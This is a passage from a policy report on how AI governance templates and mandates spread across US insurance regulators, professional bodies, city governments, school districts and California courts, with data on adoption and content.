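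Colorado chose binding rules. A 2021 statute bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. It directs the insurance commissioner to write regulations. Regulation 10-1-1 took effect in November 2023, three weeks before the NAIC's vote, and at first applied only to life insurers.

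Much of the regulation also appears in the bulletin, including board oversight, written policies, an inventory of models and checks on vendors. But Colorado insurers must do these things and report their compliance to the state, and the commissioner can penalize those that do not. The bulletin is broader because it applies to every insurer and all AI systems that affect regulated decisions, while the regulation covers named kinds of insurance and a particular kind of data.

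Colorado has also revised its rule. Amendments that took effect on 15 October 2025 extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans. In May 2026, the NAIC's list still tracked states' adoption of the December 2023 text. Colorado's officials had a reason to return to their rule because it first covered only one kind of insurance, under a statute that called for rules on others. A commissioner who has issued the bulletin has no comparable reason to reopen it, even though a letter is far easier to reissue than a regulation is to amend.

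### The questionnaire that followed

The NAIC has added to the bulletin instead of rewriting it. Its main addition is a set of questionnaires for examiners, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). Exhibit A covers the number of AI systems an insurer has, Exhibit B the AIS Program, Exhibit C high-risk models and Exhibit D the data. Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the answers show little risk.

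Insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the NAIC's AI evaluation tool before its trial began, Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Twelve states nevertheless tried it from March to September 2026. They concentrated on insurers based in their own state and on uses of AI that could do serious harm, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues (2026) in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The regulators wanted to know whether the questions helped insurers describe their governance clearly and whether examiners needed more training. Some states used the questionnaires in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them out separately.

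The published lessons from the pilot are mostly changes to the questions. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the fifth version, notes that companies in the trial often received several exhibits but may receive fewer in practice, so the drafters added an example of when an examiner should limit the inquiry. They made the request for a model inventory explicit and added questions on how insurers explain their models' decisions and oversee vendors' models. They also gave generalised linear models, an older statistical method that insurers use to set prices, their own columns in Exhibit A. Regulators had been unsure whether to include these models, because leaving them out would ignore a common source of unfair prices, while including them could classify a great deal of ordinary pricing as AI.

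The changes show where the bulletin is becoming outdated. Its definitions cover generative AI but not agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions themselves. At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best said these systems raise new questions, such as whether anyone can stop or reverse an action. The fifth version of the supplement defines agentic AI and counts it together with generative models. It also drops the definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers", a phrase the bulletin's rule about proportionate controls depends on. An insurer in an adopting state may therefore have to use two slightly different sets of definitions.

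The supplement can also spread the bulletin's ideas to states that never issued it. California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana took part in the pilot without adopting the bulletin. Yet Exhibit B opens with a request for the company's "AIS Program", a term the drafters took from the bulletin. They say the questions create no new requirements, but an insurer that expects to be asked for a program has a good reason to prepare one. The NAIC's list may therefore understate the bulletin's reach.

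The working group planned to publish two drafts for comment in the autumn and to consider a final version at the NAIC's meeting in November 2026. Like the bulletin, the supplement will be optional for states.

### Towards a model law

Progress on a model law has been slower. The working group spent most of its August 2025 meeting on reactions to its request for comments. On 29 September it discussed next steps and heard about a model AI act proposed by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). The NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) include supporting adoption of the bulletin and developing tools for examiners, but not drafting a model law. The supplement avoids the demanding vote and commitments that the NAIC requires for a model law.

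But existing law does not reach everyone involved. The statutes behind the bulletin regulate insurers, so a commissioner can tell an insurer to seek audit rights from an AI vendor but cannot use the bulletin to make the vendor agree. Another NAIC group has drafted a framework under which companies that supply data and models for pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance would register and state that they comply. Eleven comment letters objected, among other things, that vendors would be certifying things they cannot control and that confidentiality protections differ between states. The group hoped to have the framework ready for possible adoption in the autumn. Agreement has been harder to reach here, where regulators want something that existing statutes may not give them.

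In August 2026, NAIC president Scott White described the bulletin as part of a foundation for this newer work. He said that the NAIC's AI initiatives "establish shared expectations across jurisdictions" (Ross 2026, *NAIC summer 2026*).

### Lawyers and doctors

Lawyers and doctors likewise already have ethical duties that don't depend on the tools they use. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, writes model rules of conduct, and state courts adopt and enforce their own versions. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the model rules to generative AI without proposing new ones.

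Under the duty of competence, lawyers should understand what a tool can and cannot do and check its output as closely as the task requires. Under the duty of confidentiality, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering case information into a tool that learns from users' input, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, even if AI has cut a day's work to an hour. The committee also covered supervision of staff, honesty towards courts and communication with clients.

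Several state bars published guidance before the ABA did, including California in November 2023, Florida in January 2024 and Kentucky that March. North Carolina followed in November 2024, and Texas and Oregon in early 2025. Most of these texts cover similar duties. The states' rules of conduct largely follow the ABA's model rules, so a committee working through them would arrive at much the same list without copying. Counting state opinions would therefore overstate the influence of the ABA's Opinion 512.

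Similar lists of duties can still lead to different advice. The ABA's committee says lawyers should tell clients about AI when its output will influence a significant decision in the case, or when clients ask. Under Kentucky's opinion, lawyers have no general duty to disclose routine use of AI for research, with exceptions such as when they charge the client for the tool.

A bar can update such guidance by issuing another opinion, and the ABA's committee expected that it and the state bars would need to do so as tools changed. The advice on consent may become outdated first, though the duty of confidentiality will remain. That advice depends on whether a tool learns from its users' input, and many vendors now promise law firms that their products won't.

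The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, adopted its guidance on AI in April 2024. The guidance relies on the standard of care, the level of skill and judgement a doctor owes a patient. Doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be able to give their own reasons for following the AI's advice. A doctor who simply carries out a recommendation may fall short of the standard even if the patient does well. The federation advised boards to concentrate on the conduct of the doctors they license rather than try to regulate the software.

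A medical board can act on this guidance without adopting it, because the standard of care already binds every doctor in the state. The number of boards that have repeated the text would therefore be a poor measure of its influence. If an AI system prescribed medicine without a doctor, however, a medical board would have no licensee to hold to that standard, and a legislature would probably have to decide who was responsible.

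## Voluntary adoption by cities and counties

The NAIC publishes a list of the states that have issued its AI bulletin, but nobody keeps a similar list for cities and counties. Most of the evidence on how far a template has spread among them therefore comes from its issuer. The most prominent issuer is the GovAI Coalition, which public employees set up after software companies were slow to answer their questions.

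### How San José started a coalition

In 2023, staff of the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data. The companies were reluctant to answer, and staff in other governments had the same trouble, according to the GovAI Coalition's history page, *Government AI Coalition*. San José also published rules that year for its employees' use of generative AI. Officials across the country asked to use the rules, the city's privacy officer, Albert Gehami, recalled in SPUR's *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024).

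About 50 agencies joined the first meeting, a video call in early November 2023. Volunteers then drafted the templates in working groups. Slides the GovAI Coalition prepared for its members that winter set out the plan for a standard vendor form. A majority of the members present would approve the form, and the coalition would announce that it expected vendors to use it. Each agency could choose whether to formally adopt it. A yes vote therefore committed an agency to far less than a commissioner's vote for an NAIC model law, which comes with a promise to seek enactment in the commissioner's own state.

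### What each template does

The GovAI Coalition published its first set of documents on 13 March 2024. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) explains what each document is for. The documents are easiest to understand through an example purchase. Suppose a city has adopted the whole set, and its parks department wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions.

The AI Policy is the part that the city council votes on. It covers every AI system the city deploys and everyone who uses AI on the city's behalf, including contractors. It sets out principles, assigns responsibilities, lists prohibited uses and requires a review before the city buys an AI system.

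The handbook, which the coalition first published as the AI Policy Manual, tells staff how to do that review. They analyse the chatbot's risks, assess its likely impact, involve the public and, if the city goes ahead, monitor it after launch. The handbook also has sample questions for a request for proposals, the document in which a government invites companies to bid.

The vendor completes the AI FactSheet, which the coalition compares to a nutrition label. The form describes what the system can do, how well it performs and the conditions it works best in. Procurement officers collect the form, and whoever reviews AI for the city checks it against the city's needs.

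The Vendor Agreement is a contract addendum with ten provisions on topics such as performance, bias, human oversight and auditing. It also requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet answering the city's questions and to keep it up to date.

The AI Incident Response Plan covers failures after launch, such as a chatbot that leaks confidential information or routinely gives wrong answers. The city's cybersecurity, privacy and AI staff adapt it in advance so that everyone knows who has to act.

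The policy refers to the other documents, so a town that adopts it alone may require a review without having a procedure for one. The coalition advises small agencies to give the roles to existing staff, with one person filling several if necessary. One member, Nederland, Colorado, has about 1,500 residents, and in a town of that size the same employee may read the FactSheet, negotiate the contract and answer for failures.

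Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the FactSheet and the contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI. The article disclosed that one of its authors worked on AI for San José.

### Members are not adopters

The coalition has grown quickly, but its figures mostly count members.

| Date | Agencies | Individual members | Reported use of the templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 50 | – | Not yet written |
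| March 2024 | Over 150 | Over 400 | Goal of 100 adopting agencies by March 2025 |
| Autumn 2024 | Over 300 | Over 800 | Over 100 agencies had adopted some of the materials or were doing so |
| August 2025 | Over 850 | Over 2,500 | Members had based policies on them; no count |
| April 2026 | Over 900 | Over 3,000 | No figure |

The March 2024 row comes from the coalition's guide and the autumn row from SPUR. The August 2025 figures come from slides by the GovAI Coalition (2025), and the latest figures from Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

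Governments, universities, nonprofits and companies can join by submitting a registration form. Gehami's figure of more than 100 agencies is the closest thing to a count of adopters, but it is the issuer's own estimate. It also includes agencies that had started but not finished, and agencies that took the vendor documents but not the policy.

The coalition also wanted 45 write-ups of how agencies use AI by March 2025 and had more than 50 by August. It wanted 200 completed FactSheets by March 2025 but reported only a little over 50 in August. Agencies could write up their own projects, but the FactSheets depended on vendors, and the coalition had formed because it was hard to get information from vendors.

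Even if every member had adopted the policy, it would cover only a small share of local governments. The 900 member agencies include state departments, transit authorities and foreign governments, while Pennsylvania alone has 2,555 municipalities. The policy would cover a larger share of the population, because many large cities are members. By the coalition's count, its members already represented 100 million Americans in March 2024.

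An adopted document is better evidence of use than an issuer's estimate. The *San Jose AI Policy* requires the city department overseeing a purchase to obtain technical documentation from the vendor, and gives the FactSheet as an example. DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* cites a buyer's guide to generative AI and links to San José's website. These references show that DC borrowed material, but not that it adopted the policy template. The coalition asks agencies to upload the policies they adopt to a shared repository, so someone could count them and compare them with the template.

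San José's council voted in April 2026 to make the coalition an independent nonprofit, a change that would take about nine months. San José Spotlight reported that volunteers had done much of the work and that some foundations were reluctant to fund a city-run group. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition also plans to raise money from private sponsors. Paid staff should make it easier to keep the templates current. But sponsorship could become awkward if any sponsors sell AI to governments, because the coalition writes contract terms for vendors.

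### City associations mostly offer advice

Most of the city associations' AI publications explain how to write a policy and leave the wording to the city. The National League of Cities' *AI in Cities* (2025) is a report and toolkit that the league produced with Google, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Resource Explores Local Government AI Use, Offers Advice* (2024). It has two pages on developing a use policy or guidelines, followed by an FAQ template. The league's *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026), published in October, requires a login, whereas anyone can download the coalition's templates.

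In September 2024, the Michigan Municipal League worked with the University of Michigan on Odelberg's *Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Local Government*. Odelberg drew on the guidelines of more than 15 city, state and national governments to write recommendations on generative AI and a checklist for assessing tools. He advised municipalities to act without waiting for federal guidance, and to treat the handbook as a description of AI at that date. More recently, Georgia's state technology agency released a similar guide, which Quinlan (2026), in *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*, reported is meant particularly for cities and counties without AI teams.

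The League of Minnesota Cities, by contrast, offers a model policy that a council can adopt. Giving only advice avoids spreading one untested rule across a state, but it leaves the drafting to towns that may have nobody to do it.

The GovAI Coalition has members in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain, but its 2024 policy template takes its definition of AI from a US statute and its definition of an AI system from a US executive order. A British or Spanish council could borrow the template's structure but would probably have to rewrite the legal parts.

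### What published policies contain

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, analysed documents from 21 cities and counties. Fourteen made staff ultimately responsible for using AI appropriately, and at least a dozen addressed disclosing its use, according to Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025). The most common concerns were bias, unreliable output, and privacy and security. Some rules carried penalties; in Lebanon, New Hampshire, an employee who breaks the policy can lose their job.

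*AI in Local Government*, the Benton Institute's summary of the same analysis, lists five trends, one of which is that local policies draw on federal, state and other local guidance. Maddy Dwyer, one of the analysts, told Route Fifty that localities had largely borrowed language and content from other governments and organisations. Two cities may therefore have similar policies even if neither used the coalition's template.

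Liu (2026), in *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI*, found that 24 documents from major cities shared principles but not rules. Almost all listed values such as transparency and fairness. In Spokane, Washington, transparency means that people can understand a system and that its data and workings are documented. San José also expects the city to tell the public which systems it uses and why.

Only seven of Liu's 24 documents named prohibited uses. Nashville bans fully automated decisions that may substantially affect residents unless a person meaningfully oversees them. San José bans several uses, including emotion analysis and social scoring, and Long Beach names products that staff may not use, such as DeepSeek and Otter.ai. The coalition's template has a place for prohibited uses, so the other 17 cities either wrote their documents without it or left that part out. Wholesale adoption therefore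 looks uncommon even among large cities.

Both samples contain only public documents, and Liu notes that hers probably underrepresents smaller municipalities. Large cities have staff to write a policy and a website to publish it on. The two analyses are therefore weak evidence about the places that most need a template, which may not have a policy at all.

### What small governments want

For *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are only a rough guide. These municipalities are also large for Pennsylvania, where nearly 90% of municipalities have fewer than 10,000 people.

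Two-thirds of the respondents used generative AI for work at least monthly, mainly to write, summarise and take meeting notes. More than half said their workplace had rolled out an enterprise tool such as Microsoft Copilot, but over a quarter also used free personal accounts for work. Most had no policy on generative AI, and more than half of those thought one would be valuable. The largest group, about two-fifths, described their leadership's position as neutral or unclear, and only two respondents said leaders discouraged AI.

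Half of respondents named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, compared with 38% who named money. They most wanted to see how nearby governments use AI and to get basic training for office work. Written guidance ranked well below talking to peers. Silva and colleagues conclude that small governments want help writing a use policy but not another framework, and suggest that state municipal associations and regional nonprofits provide that help. A template would meet only part of this demand. It would work better with a meeting where a neighbouring borough explains which rules its staff actually follow, so that officials can learn from results as well as copy a text.

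### Asking a chatbot instead

A town with no one to draft an AI policy can now ask a chatbot for one. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, the University of North Carolina School of Government's local government law blog, cautions against copying either a chatbot's draft or another government's text. When the post's author asked ChatGPT to write a policy for a North Carolina local government, it produced 28 sections, many of them redundant. It also decided which uses to allow, which to prohibit and how risky each one was. The post argues that people who know the local law, staff and risks should make those choices.

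The length of a chatbot's draft is less of a problem than the choices in it. A second prompt could probably shorten the draft, but an official who doesn't know what to ask may not notice that the chatbot has made any choices. A template's drafters make choices too, but its users know who made them and can ask why. An association can also tell its members when it changes a template, while a town that used a chatbot won't be notified of changes its draft might need.

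The post also gives a reason to be careful with templates. Many government policies share terms, some of which seem "impractical, illogical, or unnecessary". Disclosure rules, for example, are easy to copy but hard to apply, and at least a dozen of the 21 local policies addressed disclosure. If an employee uses AI for a first draft and then rewrites most of it, a vague rule doesn't make clear whether to label the result.

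### Whether a policy reaches the purchase

Most governments buy their AI from companies, so a policy matters most if it affects what they buy. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, as the coalition was releasing its templates. The sample leans towards large cities. Ten of the 19 worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and "small" meant fewer than 200,000.

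Most of the cities planned to take selected items from the coalition's templates. They added questions from the FactSheet to their requests for proposals, and clauses from the Vendor Agreement to their contracts. But most AI never went through a formal request for proposals. An employee could use a free tool, or buy a cheap one with a government purchasing card. A city could also accept a donated system or join a contract that another government had negotiated. Vendors sometimes added AI features to software the city was using. In many of these cases the city had little chance to ask the coalition's questions or change the vendor's terms.

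Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which could also cover free and cheap tools. Its effect depended on whether the reviewer could stop a purchase. In one city with a mandatory review, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and she refused to buy the product. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

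Even when vendors answered questions, city staff could not always judge the answers. One privacy specialist asked how her department could tell whether a vendor's R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model fits the data, was good. Existing reform efforts deliberately left each city to set such thresholds. That makes a template easier to adopt anywhere, but it leaves the hardest technical judgement to cities that may have no one able to make it.

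The coalition's policy requires a review and covers all AI systems an agency deploys, so on paper it includes free tools. A city that copies only the contract clauses leaves those tools out. The town of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, has its own procedures, which require staff to get approval before using even a free AI service for work. The interviews are more than two years old, and the seven cities may have closed some of these gaps since. But in Pennsylvania, staff were still using personal accounts for government work in 2026, which contract clauses would not have covered.

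## What happens when a law requires a policy by a deadline

An adoption mandate rules out having no policy, but somebody still has to write the text that a board votes on, and a deadline limits how long that can take. Since 2024, schools in Tennessee and Ohio and courts in California have faced such deadlines. Tennessee's law came before any template, California's court rule came after one, and Ohio had one template before its law and another after it.

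### Tennessee: a law without a text

Tennessee enacted Public Chapter 550 on 11 March 2024. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* (2024) required every school board and charter school to adopt a policy on how students, teachers and staff use AI for teaching and assignments. They had sixteen weeks, until 1 July, to send the state education department the policy and explain how they would enforce it in the coming school year. The same report is due every July. Public universities had an extra year, and a governing board that missed the deadline had to explain why before a legislative committee. The law sets no such consequence for school boards.

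The law defines AI but leaves the content of the policy to the boards, as its sponsors intended. "We're not telling them what their policy should be," State Senator Joey Hensley told Education Week (2024), adding that he expected boards to have experts to advise them. K-12 Dive, an education news site that followed two districts that spring, reported that the state education department had published no recommendations either.

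One of them, Oak Ridge, has about 5,000 students. A committee of teachers and administrators there had been working on AI procedures since the previous autumn, and it had studied other states' guidance and had a draft. The district still decided to wait for the Tennessee School Boards Association's model policy before asking its board to vote on a formal policy. Milan, with about 2,000 students, planned to build on the association's model from the start. Its superintendent, Jonathan Criswell, thought most districts would probably do the same at first.

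The association's template, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Programs* (2024), is two pages long and numbered 4.214. One version is dated 18 June 2024, 13 days before the first reports were due. The association may have circulated earlier drafts, but a board that waited for this version probably had time for only one regular meeting.

Under the template, staff and students may use AI, but they may use only approved programs for teaching or students' work. Technology staff check each program against district policy and privacy law, and the director of schools (Tennessee's term for a superintendent) approves it. Employees may not enter personal, financial or other confidential information into an AI system. They must check its output before using it, and must disclose their use of AI if not doing so would break the tool's terms, mislead a supervisor or violate the teachers' code of ethics. Teachers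 may let students use approved programs once the students have been taught responsible use. The district must also train staff, notify parents and publish its list of approved programs.

The last clause sets a yearly schedule for the reporting the law requires. Each June the director reports to the board on enforcement, and the approved report goes to the state by 1 July. A board that adopted the two-page policy therefore had a policy to file and a procedure for filing again the next year.

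The template gives less help with the hardest question, because the association did not explain "the difference between cheating and seeking support" that students must learn. Oak Ridge and Milan were both struggling with the distinction in the spring, and Criswell thought specific rules on plagiarism might have to wait a year.

Many districts adopted the template unchanged, and some others rewrote it to put more weight on personalised learning, according to *Tennessee Opportunity for AI in Education*, a May 2025 memo by the Nashville education group SCORE. The memo's example of a rewrite is Nashville's school district, which kept the association's title. The district's policy allows AI features in Microsoft Copilot and the design tool Canva, and lets staff request other programs, according to Tennessee Firefly's *Metro Nashville Public Schools approves new AI policy guidelines*.

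SCORE gives no number for "many", and nobody seems to have published a count or a comparison of the districts' policies. Either would be fairly easy to produce, since every district must send its policy to the state each year. For now, the evidence of wholesale copying in Tennessee is a statement by SCORE, which works closely with the districts, though the statement fits what Criswell predicted.

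A year after the first deadline, Glover (2025), in *Survey Findings Capture AI Use in Tennessee School Districts*, reported what district leaders thought of their policies. SCORE and its partners surveyed all 147 districts and received 86 replies, three-quarters of them from superintendents or directors. Half of the respondents wanted more on support and training in their policy, and about 40% wanted more on data privacy, security and the opportunities for innovation. The association's template covers training and privacy, so leaders who had copied it probably found those clauses insufficient, but Glover does not separate the districts that copied from those that didn't.

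Respondents also varied in how well they knew their own district's policy, although every board had to tell the state how it would enforce one. Officials in the 61 districts that did not reply may know theirs no better. Teachers can be even less informed. In a national survey that Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation published in May 2026, 82% of teachers said they had received no formal guidance on using AI in their jobs, according to K-12 Dive.

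### Ohio: templates before and after the law

Ohio took longer to mandate policies. The state and a partner organisation, the AI Education Project, published a toolkit for districts in February 2024. That November, a coalition of educators, businesses and officials recommended that every district adopt a policy, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*. The Ohio School Boards Association also had AI templates for its members, but it saw no clear trend in whether schools were adopting them, Children InfoBank reported. Franklin, Tipp City and Northmont had policies, while many other districts had none.

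Ohio's 2025 state budget created *Section 3301.24 Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) of the Ohio Revised Code, which gave the education department until 31 December to write a model policy. It required schools to adopt that text or another by 1 July 2026. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2025) released its model on 30 December, one day before the deadline.

In footnotes to the state's model policy, the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce credits the definition of AI to a federal statute, the definition of generative AI to the state's administrative code, and the definition of an "AI tool" to the school boards association's sample policy, EDEC. A district that copied the state's model instead of the association's sample therefore still adopted a line of the association's text. Tennessee's legislators had used almost the same federal definition of AI, so a comparison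 of the two states' documents would show a long matching passage even if neither state had looked at the other's.

The rest of the model is fairly general. Each district sets up a standing workgroup of educators, board members, students and outside representatives, and vets tools for privacy before buying them. Staff and students may not use unapproved tools, and AI-generated work may not replace a student's own. Teachers may not assign work that requires a tool the school cannot provide. Districts write their own procedures for suspected cheating.

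Soon after Ohio released its model policy, Chris Woolard, the department's chief integration officer, said he expected to "come back and revise this policy", according to GovTech's *Ohio's School AI Policy Expected to Evolve With Technology*. But section 3301.24 sets only one adoption deadline, so a district that copied the first version has met it, even if the department later changes the policy.

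The law firm KJK argued in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), published three weeks before the deadline, that copying the state's model policy makes a district compliant but not safe. Its main example is special education. In a 2025 case, a dyslexic student in Tennessee had graduated with a 3.4 grade average by dictating a topic, having a program such as ChatGPT write the paper, and running the result through Grammarly. A federal appeals court held that the school system had denied him an appropriate education, because the tools hid his inability to read and nobody had taught him to. The ruling also binds schools in Ohio, but Ohio's model mentions special education only in a list of workgroup members and a suggestion to review related policies. The June 2024 version of Tennessee's template does not mention it.

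KJK found other gaps. The model does not cover AI-detection software, which wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers in one study. It cites Braden's Law on intimate images, but that law concerns sexual extortion and has no provisions on AI fakes. KJK sells advice on AI policies, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but readers can check them against the model's text. The firm still recommends the model as a starting point. It advises boards to adopt something by July and to schedule the first amendment for the following school year.

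Some districts did more than copy the model policy. Columbus adopted its own on 31 March 2026. Its schools use Microsoft Copilot as their main AI service and do not authorise the use of consumer chatbots with student information. WHIO-TV reported in August that some districts near Dayton had spent a long time preparing before the requirement took effect. In September, *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) found that each district was taking its own approach.

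It is unclear how many districts met the deadline or adopted the model unchanged. Unlike Tennessee's law, the clauses that set the deadlines do not require districts to file their policies with the state. The Dayton Daily News reported that the legislature directed the department to collect data on how schools use AI, which might eventually provide an answer. Anyone counting copied policies would have to compare them with more than the state's model, because Ohio boards can also draw on the association's sample, and many use a commercial policy service such as Neola.

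### California's courts: a template before the rule

California's Chief Justice set up an AI task force in May 2024, and that September it surveyed every court in the state. *Model Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Greenwood, 2025) presented the results to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts. Of the 45 courts that replied, 19 were already using generative AI and another 19 planned to start. Only six had a policy, so at least 13 courts were using it without one. Twenty-one planned to write one, and many were waiting for a model policy.

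The task force announced its model policy in February 2025. The policy bars court staff from putting confidential information into public AI systems, and requires anyone who uses AI material to check it for errors and bias and take responsibility for it. Courts could adopt the model, change or delete any provision, or not use it at all.

The Judicial Council of California approved Rule 10.430 on 18 July. The rule, set out in *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), required any court that did not prohibit generative AI to adopt a use policy by 15 December. The policy must cover staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. A separate, non-binding standard covers judges' work on cases.

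Unlike the school laws in Tennessee and Ohio, the rule specifies some of what a policy must contain. Every policy must protect confidential information, forbid unlawful discrimination, and require users to check accuracy, remove biased or harmful material, label work that consists entirely of AI output, and comply with existing law and ethics codes. An official comment adds that a court can comply by adopting the model policy's required sections word for word or by using substantially similar language.

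The task force considered making the model policy compulsory but decided against it. According to its report, in the same file as the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), courts would use AI in different ways and had different numbers of IT staff, so each was best placed to decide how strict or detailed its policy should be. The task force kept examples and suggestions in the model because it could revise a model more quickly than a rule. It also wrote the rule around risks, such as leaks and errors, because a list of permitted tools would soon be out of date.

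Nineteen people and organisations commented on the draft, and only two supported it as it stood. Two commenters wanted a single set of rules for every court. One judge wanted to ban AI from judges' decisions for now and add further provisions once the technology, education and ethical guidance had developed. The task force replied that courts had to address the main risks however the technology developed.

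Another judge, Curtis Karnow of San Francisco, noticed that the draft applied only to courts that permitted generative AI. A court that had never taken a position could therefore have let its staff use AI without any policy. The task force changed the wording to cover every court that "does not prohibit" generative AI, and promised a second model policy for courts that wanted a ban.

Between February and July, the model and the rule came to differ on when AI output needs a label. The original model required a label when AI output made up a substantial portion of a published work, while the rule requires one only when the whole work is AI output. A court that had promptly copied the model therefore had a stricter labelling duty than the rule imposes, which the rule allows. In July, Hill (2025) told the Judicial Council in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in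 Court-Related Work* that updates to the model were coming.

Courts could have avoided writing a policy by banning generative AI, but few seem to have done so. The law firm Walsworth (2025) reported in early December that no California court had banned it completely. *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026) reported in March that most of the state's 58 superior (trial) courts had decided to allow it.

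The Santa Barbara Superior Court's policy (2025), whose file name includes the date of the deadline, follows the rule's wording closely in places. It requires users to comply with "ethical and professional conduct rules, codes, and policies", a phrase from the rule, and its clause on labels is also close to the rule's. It also requires strong passwords, which the rule does not. The matches are hard to interpret because the rule and the model policy came from the same task force and have similar content. Santa Barbara could have taken the wording from either, and any court that wrote its own text to meet the six requirements would have ended up with similar provisions.

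### Why deadlines lead to copying

The three groups of adopters had very different amounts of time to work with a ready text.

| | Tennessee schools | Ohio schools | California courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Law enacted 11 March 2024 | Statute in force 30 September 2025 | Rule adopted 18 July 2025 |
| Main template | Association's, version of 18 June 2024 | State's, 30 December 2025 | Task force's, February 2025 |
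| Deadline | 1 July 2024 | 1 July 2026 | 15 December 2025 |
| Time from template to deadline | 13 days | Six months | Almost ten months |
| Content the mandate requires | None | None | Six requirements |

A school board that meets once a month and reads a new policy at two meetings before it votes would have had about four meetings in Tennessee's sixteen weeks. The two readings would leave perhaps two months to find out what the law requires, consult teachers, write the policy and have a lawyer check it. Oak Ridge's committee had already spent longer than that on its procedures.

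A school board facing a deadline has little reason to write its own AI policy. A copied policy and a carefully written one both satisfy a law that requires only a policy, and copying takes a few hours. The benefits of careful drafting come after the deadline, for instance when a student disputes an accusation of cheating. The mandates in Tennessee and Ohio coerced boards only into having some policy, and the shortage of time pushed them towards a particular one.

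Copying can also be the legally safer choice. A California court that copies the model's required sections knows it complies, without having to check that its own wording is close enough to the rule. Ohio's statute names the state's model as an acceptable choice, so a district that adopts it doesn't have to argue that its policy qualifies.

The prospect of a template can discourage independent drafting. Oak Ridge had a draft but held back its formal policy until the association published something. Many California courts were waiting for a model in September 2024, although 19 courts were already using the technology. Each has good reason to wait, since drafting early may mean doing the work twice. But if most wait, there will be few independent policies to compare with the template when it arrives.

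Districts sometimes copy without a deadline. Lakeview's draft, for example, copied much of Minnesota's voluntary template. Columbus showed that a district can also face a deadline and not copy. The best contrast with Tennessee is probably Montana, where GovTech reported that three districts were still weighing the association's text about eight months after its release. The comparison is rough, because three districts are too few to generalize from and the two states' texts differ.

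Hansen and Jansa found that legislatures with few resources rewrote complex bills about as much as better-resourced ones. Those legislatures could choose when to act. A small school district may be just as willing to adapt a complicated text but unable to do it in 13 days.

### Which states now require policies

At least eight states require school districts to adopt rules on AI. K-12 Dive counted six in the summer of 2026, with laws in Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia following earlier ones in Tennessee and Ohio. The Education Commission of the States (2026) also lists Arkansas, where a 2025 law on public bodies covers school districts. Florida's state board of education voted to add a similar requirement in September 2026, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The number will probably grow, since FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker*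 (2026) listed 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states in June, though only some of them concern local policies.

| State | Mandate | What local policies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 2024 law | No required content |
| Arkansas | 2025 law covering public bodies | Define authorised uses and leave final decisions to a human employee |
| Ohio | 2025 budget law | No required content |
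| Idaho | 2026 law | Follow the state's framework for generative AI |
| Maryland | 2026 law | Follow state guidance; districts also appoint an AI coordinator |
| Oklahoma | 2026 law | Cover approved and prohibited uses, data protection, openness with families and periodic review |
| Virginia | 2026 law | Follow state guidance |
| Florida | 2026 state board rule | Add AI requirements to the internet safety policy |

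The 2026 laws differ from the earlier ones in who decides what the policies say. Tennessee's legislature required a policy but left the association to supply its content. In Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia, the state education department must write guidance, and local policies must be in line with it. Oklahoma's law also bars using AI as the main basis for grading, discipline or placement, and lets parents keep their children from using AI tools without academic penalty. Districts there have until the 2027–28 school year to adopt a policy.

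School boards associations will probably still write templates in these states, but the work will be closer to putting official guidance into policy language. Local policies may then share the main rules whether or not boards copy one another, as in California's courts.

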